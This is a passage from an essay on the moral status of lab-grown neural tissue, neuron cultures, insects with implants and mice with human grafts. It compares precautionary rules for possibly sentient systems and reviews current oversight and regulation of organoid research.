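Lavazza and Reichlin object that basing moral status on observable relationships would exclude an isolated organoid even if it were suffering. It could also lead people to grant status to something that cannot suffer. If a company moved a culture from a server rack into a robot with large eyes, people would probably become fonder of it, but the cells would be no better able to suffer.

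Relationships can still affect what people owe to a being that already has moral status. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue that the creators of artificial life may have special obligations to it, like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child. Parents owe more to their own child than to a neighbour's, although both children have the same moral status. Similarly, a company that created a sentient cell culture would have stronger duties to it than a stranger would.

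Respect can also be a reason for restraint when a being has no moral status. Lavazza and Reichlin compare growing brain tissue with using artificial wombs. They worry that turning processes of the human body into laboratory techniques encourages people to treat human life as a tool. Researchers could study whether it changes people's attitudes in this way. Even if Lavazza and Reichlin are right, the practice would harm people rather than the tissue.

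### How much a being counts

Whether a being counts morally and how much it counts are separate questions. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that "pain is pain" but thinks killing a chicken is less wrong than killing a human being, because the human has different capacities and has friends and relatives who would suffer. Jeff McMahan also thinks killing a cow is less wrong than killing a person, but he finds it less intuitive that the cow's physical suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person.

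There are two ways to explain such differences. One is to give equal weight to equal interests and point out that some beings have more at stake. A person who dies loses plans and relationships that a chicken never had. The other is to say that moral status comes in degrees, so the same interest counts for less in some beings. Porsdam Mann and colleagues take the second approach and suggest that a being may have partial status in proportion to its morally relevant capacities.

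Suppose a mouse and a culture feel equally intense pain for a minute. If equal interests have equal weight, the two minutes are equally bad. But if the culture has a tenth of the mouse's status, ten minutes of its pain are as bad as one minute of the mouse's. Even at that lower weight, the pain could matter a great deal if a company kept thousands of cultures running.

The harm of being killed is separate from the harm of pain. DishBrain's cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in every session. If such a culture had brief experiences but no lasting memories or plans, killing it painlessly would harm it less than it would harm an animal that remembers and looks ahead.

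DeGrazia separates basic moral status from rights. He thinks every sentient being counts substantially, so nobody may override a canary's need to fly just for the pleasure of owning a pretty bird. Persons may also have rights that protect them from being sacrificed for the common good. He tentatively connects these rights with narrative identity, the ability to see one's own life as a kind of story. No current hybrid made from cultured tissue comes close to having this ability, but a person with a brain implant plainly has it.

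Lavazza and Reichlin place a sentient organoid below humans and probably below the higher mammals, but suggest that it might rank above a mouse or a parrot, just as people generally rank humans above other animals. This again treats human origin as a ground for moral status, and it fails for the same reason as before. A mouse explores, plays and cares for its young, and a barely sentient organoid would do none of this. *Organoid Ethical Typology* offers a more defensible rule: people should treat potentially sentient organoids on a par with other sentient beings in the laboratory.

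Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues against matching degrees of moral status to degrees of consciousness. One problem is that a drowsy person is in some sense less conscious than an alert one but has just as strong a claim not to be hurt. Another is that "more conscious" can mean being more awake, having richer perceptions or being more aware of oneself, and these need not increase together.

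### Five hybrids compared

The table applies the grounds to five systems from earlier sections, though the mouse with a human graft is not strictly a hybrid.

| Ground | Muscle-driven swimmer | Cockroach with an implant | Culture playing a game | Organoid with a trained readout | Mouse with a human graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | No evidence | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, but less certain if its own cortex is missing |
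| Neutral experience | No evidence | Realistic possibility | Unlikely, though IIT suggests some | Unlikely, though IIT suggests some | Likely, with the same doubt |
| Agency | None | Yes, though the implant interferes | Minimal, if it really learns | None, since the software does the task | Yes |
| Being alive | Living cells only | Whole organism | Living cells only | Living tissue only | Whole organism |
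| Human cells | Usually not | No | In some experiments | Yes, in the Braille study | Partly |
| Potential to become a person | No | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Relationships | Maker only | Maker and keeper | Maker, and perhaps an audience | Maker only | Keepers who care for it |
| Where the grounds disagree | Only life and relationships offer it anything | Strong on sentience, nothing from human origin | Human origin and minimal agency favour it, sentience hardly does | Human origin favours it, sentience hardly does | They disagree mainly about how much it counts |

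Human origin and sentience, as grounds for moral status, conflict most sharply when a cockroach with implants is compared with a human brain organoid. The organoid would have the stronger claim if human origin were a good ground, but the cockroach has the stronger claim if sentience is what matters, because the evidence that insects feel is much better than the evidence that any tissue in a dish does. Ethicists have nevertheless written far more about brain organoids than about insects with implants.

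Whether the game-playing culture has moral status depends on whether agency must be conscious to confer it. If pursuing a goal were enough, the culture would have some status once it had clearly learned to play. But the chess program would have some too, which is a good reason to reject the idea that pursuing a goal is enough.

The grounds for moral status differ least in the case of the mouse. It was probably sentient before it received human cells, or would have been if researchers had not removed most of its cortex, so its moral status does not come from the graft. The graft could still change how much the mouse has at stake, for example by making it more anxious or restoring an ability it had lost. An ethics committee would have to judge that from the mouse's experience and abilities, not from the percentage of human cells in its brain.

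## Treating a hybrid whose sentience is uncertain

People who own or experiment on hybrids have to decide how to treat them before anyone knows whether they are sentient. A common starting point is the precautionary principle that people should take reasonable steps against a serious harm even when they are uncertain about it. The principle doesn't specify how much evidence of sentience is enough to require such steps, or how extensive the steps should be.

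### Three rules for precaution

The most cautious rule is to treat a system as sentient if nobody can rule out that it is. Takuya Niikawa and his colleagues come close to this view. Croxford and Bayne report that Niikawa's group recommends assuming for now that current neural organoids are conscious and can have a range of experiences.

Croxford and Bayne object that taking precautions whenever consciousness is possible would extend them much too far, because on some accounts of consciousness, plants and large language models could be conscious. They would take precautions only if consciousness in that kind of system is "a live possibility given assumptions that command broad assent" among experts. They think newborn babies, some patients with severe brain damage and many animals meet this condition, but organoids with no input or output do not.

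Jonathan Birch sets out a third rule in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. People should then choose proportionate precautions, which reduce the risk adequately without going further than reasonably necessary. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge what is proportionate, because the answer depends on values as well as science.

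Birch's approach gives more weight to minority theories than Croxford and Bayne's does. In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2020) proposed taking precautions if an organoid contains any structure or mechanism that is sufficient for experience in humans according to at least one serious and credible theory, even if that theory has few supporters and fairly weak evidence. The proposal would call for precautions with an organoid that has a working midbrain, because that is sufficient for experience according to Björn Merker's theory.

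The table shows how each rule would probably apply today.

| System | Any possibility | Croxford and Bayne | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Precautions | None | None |
| Insect with an implant | Precautions | Probably precautions | Precautions |
| Cortical organoid without input or output | Precautions | None | None yet |
| Organoid with a working midbrain but no input or output | Precautions | None | Precautions |
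| Culture playing a game | Precautions | Unsettled, because their argument excludes tissue connected to a computer | None yet |

A drawback of relying on broad agreement among experts is that they can agree on a mistake. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because doctors doubted that babies could feel pain. A rule requiring broad agreement would have protected those babies too late.

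Birch and Browning's 2020 proposal, by contrast, could cover nearly every dish of neurons, because integrated information theory (IIT), which is arguably a serious theory, implies that almost any tissue with feedback loops has some experience. Birch's later definition mostly avoids this problem because IIT gives no indication of what would be good or bad for a culture, so nobody could use it to design a precaution. For hybrids, Birch's later rule seems the best of the three, since it allows for minority theories but requires people to know what they would be protecting the system from.

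### "Not impossible" and "likely"

Arguments for precaution often depend on the word "possible", which can mean either that nobody has ruled something out or that there is a real chance of it. A householder can never rule out a gas leak, but has a reason to leave the house only if they smell gas.

An argument about organoids can slip from one meaning to the other:

1. It is possible that this organoid is sentient.
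2. If it is possible that something is sentient, we should protect it.
3. So we should protect this organoid.

The first statement is easy to accept if "possible" means only "not impossible". The second is plausible if "possible" means that there is a real chance. If the word means a real chance in both statements, the first needs evidence, and if it means only "not impossible" in both, the second would also require people to protect thermostats.

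Sceptics can make the reverse mistake. Even if they show that sentience in an organoid is unlikely, the chance may still be large enough to matter, just as a house fire is unlikely but still worth insuring against.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cultures, and each receives random pulses after its mistakes for a total of 50 hours a year. Assume that all of those hours would be unpleasant if the cultures were sentient, and that sparing a being one such hour is worth £100. The company could change its software to remove the pulses, but the cultures would then learn more slowly, which would cost £25,000 a year. These numbers are invented.

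If p is the probability that the cultures are sentient, the expected number of unpleasant hours avoided is

p × 1,000 × 50

and the change is worth making if that number, multiplied by £100, is more than £25,000.

| Probability of sentience (invented) | Expected hours avoided | Cost per expected hour | Worth it at £100 an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | £5 | Yes |
| 1% | 500 | £50 | Yes |
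| 0.1% | 50 | £500 | No |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | £500,000 | No |

The safeguard is worth having if the probability that the culture is sentient is above 0.5%. If an hour of the culture's suffering counted for only a tenth as much, the probability would have to be above 5%. A cheaper safeguard would be worth having at a lower probability.

The calculation also assumes that removing the pulses would help. If high entropy feels bad, DishBrain's results suggest that silence could be worse than random pulses. Birch's requirement that people be able to identify welfare risks is meant for cases like this.

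### Tiny probabilities

Now suppose the company runs ten million cultures and can still remove the pulses for £25,000. Even if the probability of sentience is only one in a million, the change would avoid an expected 500 hours, worth £50,000, so the company should make it. With enough cultures, any probability above zero would justify almost any expense.

Many people think this reasoning is mistaken. Cultures grown in the same way are probably either all sentient or all not, so adding more increases the possible harm but not the probability of harm. If the chance of sentience is one in a million, the company would almost certainly be spending money to protect cultures that aren't sentient. Anyone could also make a similar case for protecting computer chips by assigning them a tiny probability of sentience and pointing out how many there are.

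One answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Birch does by requiring a realistic possibility. But any exact threshold is arbitrary, and people act on very small probabilities in other areas. Aircraft engineers, for example, try to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure below about one in a billion per flying hour. They base their figures on test results and accident records, but nobody has data that could distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance that a culture is sentient from a one-in-a-million chance. Such figures are made up, which is a better reason to set them aside than their small size.

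Tiny probabilities can also favour the research. Any given organoid experiment has a small chance of leading to a treatment that spares millions of people years of suffering, and a safeguard might delay that treatment. Anyone who defends safeguards by appealing to remote possibilities has to count this one too.

### Possible measures and their costs

**Size and age limits** are easy to check but only loosely related to sentience. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu argue that organoids need no extra regulation until they resemble the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. Birch and Browning reply that nobody knows when sentience begins in a fetus, and cite a suggestion that it might be as early as 12 weeks, when the first known fibres grow from the thalamus towards the cortex. They would rather look for signs of sentience in organoids directly and use the results to learn about fetuses.

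A limit on the size of each organoid would also fail to cover assembloids, which are made of connected organoids. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford University, points out in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain. Feng Guo, who built Brainoware, has made phone-sized devices that link half a dozen organoids by wire and hopes to scale up to hundreds of clusters of neurons, according to Zimmer (2025). An age limit would end some of the most informative research. Paola Arlotta's oldest organoids at Harvard are now seven years old, and she is giving others light-sensitive cells to see whether stimulation makes them more complex.

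**Review triggers** are features that would oblige researchers to seek ethical approval before continuing. In *Neural organoids*, the UK's Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that these could include greater biological complexity, a connection to a computer, a transplant into an animal embryo, or an attempt to reproduce responses to pain. The main drawback is the time committees would spend on reviews, though false alarms would also delay research. Any trigger that relies on a measurement would be only as reliable as the test used.

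**Avoiding circuits for pain** would remove one obvious way a hybrid could suffer, but scientists build these circuits to study pain. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory gave its four-part assembloid a mutation that makes people highly sensitive to pain, and its parts then fired even more closely in sync. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun told Zimmer that today's assembloids are too simple to suffer. He would worry more about tissue with memory and continuous experience, which might come to dread a pain signal. A narrower rule could allow pain circuits but require a review before anyone combined them with tissue that can form lasting memories.

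Researchers could easily use **anaesthetics** before destroying tissue. Using them during an experiment would often defeat its purpose, because they suppress the activity that the researchers want to record. For example, a culture under deep anaesthesia could not play *Pong*.

**Rules for ending experiments** already exist for animals. Researchers decide in advance which signs of distress will make them stop, and when they stop, they usually kill the animal painlessly. Tissue in a dish shows no distress, so researchers would have to choose an electrical sign whose meaning is uncertain. They would also have to decide whether to destroy the tissue, which would be right if it was suffering but might deprive it of something if its experiences were good. It would make sense to settle both questions before the experiment starts, when nobody has results to protect yet.

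### Guidelines and the Asilomar meeting

Most oversight of neural organoids is advisory. The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the main guidelines, which universities, funders and journals use. The society found no evidence that organoids are conscious or feel pain, but it tells researchers to watch for ethical issues as the tissue becomes more complex. Under the guidelines, researchers only have to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue is. The society has substantially revised the guidelines only three times in 18 years. Hyun, who led the group that wrote the 2021 section on organoids, told Hamilton (2025) that the group had wanted to wait and see how the research progressed. He thinks the time to recommend oversight has come sooner than expected.

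In a report also from 2021, the US National Academies judged it extremely unlikely that organoids would have anything recognisable as consciousness or pain in the foreseeable future. The report was thorough, but the academies write such reports only when someone pays for them, so they may never update it.

In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid* (November 2025), Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues called for a continuing international process to monitor and advise the field. Four days after the article appeared, Pașca and Greely, another of its 17 authors, opened a three-day conference at Asilomar, where scientists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Seventy people attended, including patient advocates and journalists, according to Stanford University's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026).

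The full report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference records agreement that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, because there is no central record. Participants generally preferred guidance to binding rules and wanted that guidance to place little burden on scientists.

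They did not settle whether to create a new oversight body or use existing ones, who would pay for it, or to whom it would answer. They suggested review triggers based on size, complexity and function, but set no threshold for any of them. Greely told Undark that most people seemed to want something to look at the field, but that he saw no obvious consensus on "what that should be, or what 'looking at' meant". The report recommends spending two to three years drafting guidelines, building a monitoring system and designing an organisation to continue the work.

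China has gone further in its written guidance. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialist committees, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and several methods of monitoring for signs of consciousness. But they don't give numerical limits either, so a laboratory would find it hard to know whether it had broken the guidelines.

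### Companies that sell or rent living neurons

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no law in the UK, the United States, Germany or China that deals specifically with what people may do to lab-grown neural tissue. Britain's Human Tissue Act covers cells taken from a person but excludes material created outside the body, such as organoids and cultures grown from stem cell lines. In the United States, organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level. Federally funded researchers face more oversight, but privately funded ones can avoid much of it.

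As Greely put it in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025), there are committees for research on humans and for research on animals, but organoids are neither. A business can therefore do a lot without asking for approval. A CL1 from Cortical Labs costs about $35,000. FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access to its organoids, and customers do not have to disclose what they plan to do with them. The council's survey does not cover the law in Australia, where Cortical Labs is based, or Switzerland, where FinalSpark is based.

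Guidelines work mainly because journals can refuse papers and funders can withhold grants. A company that earns its money from customers doesn't need publications or grants, though it may want them for its reputation. The suppliers of its cells may have more influence over it. The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would not meet British legal or ethical standards.

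Mestre and colleagues consider existing research ethics rules necessary but not sufficient for biohybrid robots. They suggest mandatory ethical impact assessments, guidelines for the humane treatment of robots that might be sentient, and clear responsibility for misuse. As a modest first step, companies could record what customers do to living tissue and how long each culture survives. These records would cost little to keep, and if the evidence of sentience improved, nobody could say how many cultures were at risk without them.

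### Insects and grafted animals

In Britain, a mouse with a human graft has much stronger protection than a culture or an insect. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. The researcher, the laboratory and the project each need a licence, and an ethics body reviews the plan. Researchers must also replace animals, use fewer of them or reduce their suffering where they can.

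The Act does not cover insects, so engineers do not need a licence under it to put electrodes into a cockroach. Neural tissue in a dish is not protected either, but a consistent policy would protect insects first because they are better candidates for sentience. Engineers could start by anaesthetising insects during surgery, as Le and colleagues did with their beetles, and by limiting the voltage and length of each steering session.

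The rules for grafted animals have gaps too. The 2011 guidance that British regulators use requires specialist scrutiny if an experiment might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way, but it doesn't define "human-like" or mention organoids. American committees judge how much suffering a procedure may cause from what they already know about the species' capacities, but a graft might change those capacities. Birch and Browning give the example of a cage that is stimulating enough for an ordinary rodent but agonisingly boring for one with enhanced abilities. They recommend that reviewers count ignorance of the animal's needs as a risk in its own right. Hyun's most immediate concern is also for these animals rather than for organoids in dishes.

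### Donor consent

Many donors have given broad consent for research and may not know that their cells could become an organoid, let alone part of a computer. Some participants in US studies saw an organoid as an extension of the donor. Greely thinks controversial uses need "something more than just a blanket consent". But researchers cannot describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. Donors who change their minds may also be unable to withdraw cells that have already become a stem cell line.

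China's guidelines favour dynamic consent, in which researchers ask donors again when the work takes an unexpected direction. This respects donors' wishes but costs money, and some donors would rather not hear from researchers again. The Asilomar participants did not agree on a solution. Asking new donors a separate question about brain tissue, animal transplants and computing would deal with much of the problem at little cost.

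### The case against new laws

Greely and Pașca support further oversight of organoids, and organised the Asilomar meeting to bring it about. People sometimes assume they oppose it because they doubt that today's organoids are sentient. Greely says he isn't worried yet, and compares an organoid to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. Pașca wants oversight based on what organoids are rather than on what people hope or fear. He told Zimmer that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous".

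The Nuffield Council gives a fuller argument against legislating now. It regards current organoids as models of brain tissue that are too simple to be sentient, so it thinks a law would be premature and disproportionate. Laws are also slow to pass and hard to change, so one written for today's organoids could soon be out of date. The council prefers guidance that can change with the science, and recommends that the government prepare options for regulation in case the evidence changes.

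Exaggerated claims about thinking tissue could also lead to hasty laws. Greely remembers that after Dolly the cloned sheep was born, countries and American states began banning human cloning long before anyone had cloned a human embryo.

Delay could also harm patients. Pașca's team used organoids to find a drug that corrects faulty wiring caused by Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder, and in late 2025 was testing its safety in animals before a clinical trial. Patient advocates at Asilomar wanted responsible oversight but did not want research to slow down. Organoids might also replace some laboratory animals, which are far more likely to suffer. If organoids needed the same paperwork as mice, scientists would have less reason to switch. Organoid research still uses some animals, though, because scientists often grow organoids in a gel made from mouse tumours. One mouse provides enough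 gel for 64 to 192 organoids.

Birch and Browning answer that research can continue under regulation, as animal research does under licence. Few people accept the possible loss of medical advances as a reason to leave animal research unregulated. A committee could approve work on a possibly sentient organoid if the benefits were large and no simpler tissue would do. Birch and Browning agreed in 2020 that the technology had not reached that point, but wanted governments to prepare regulatory changes in advance because regulation moves slowly.

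The case against a new law is convincing for the organoids that most medical researchers use today. It is weaker for commercial computing, such as training cultures to play *Doom*, because no patients are waiting for the results and requiring records would delay little of value. It also does not justify leaving insects unprotected, because the argument that the tissue is too simple to be sentient does not apply to an animal with a working brain.
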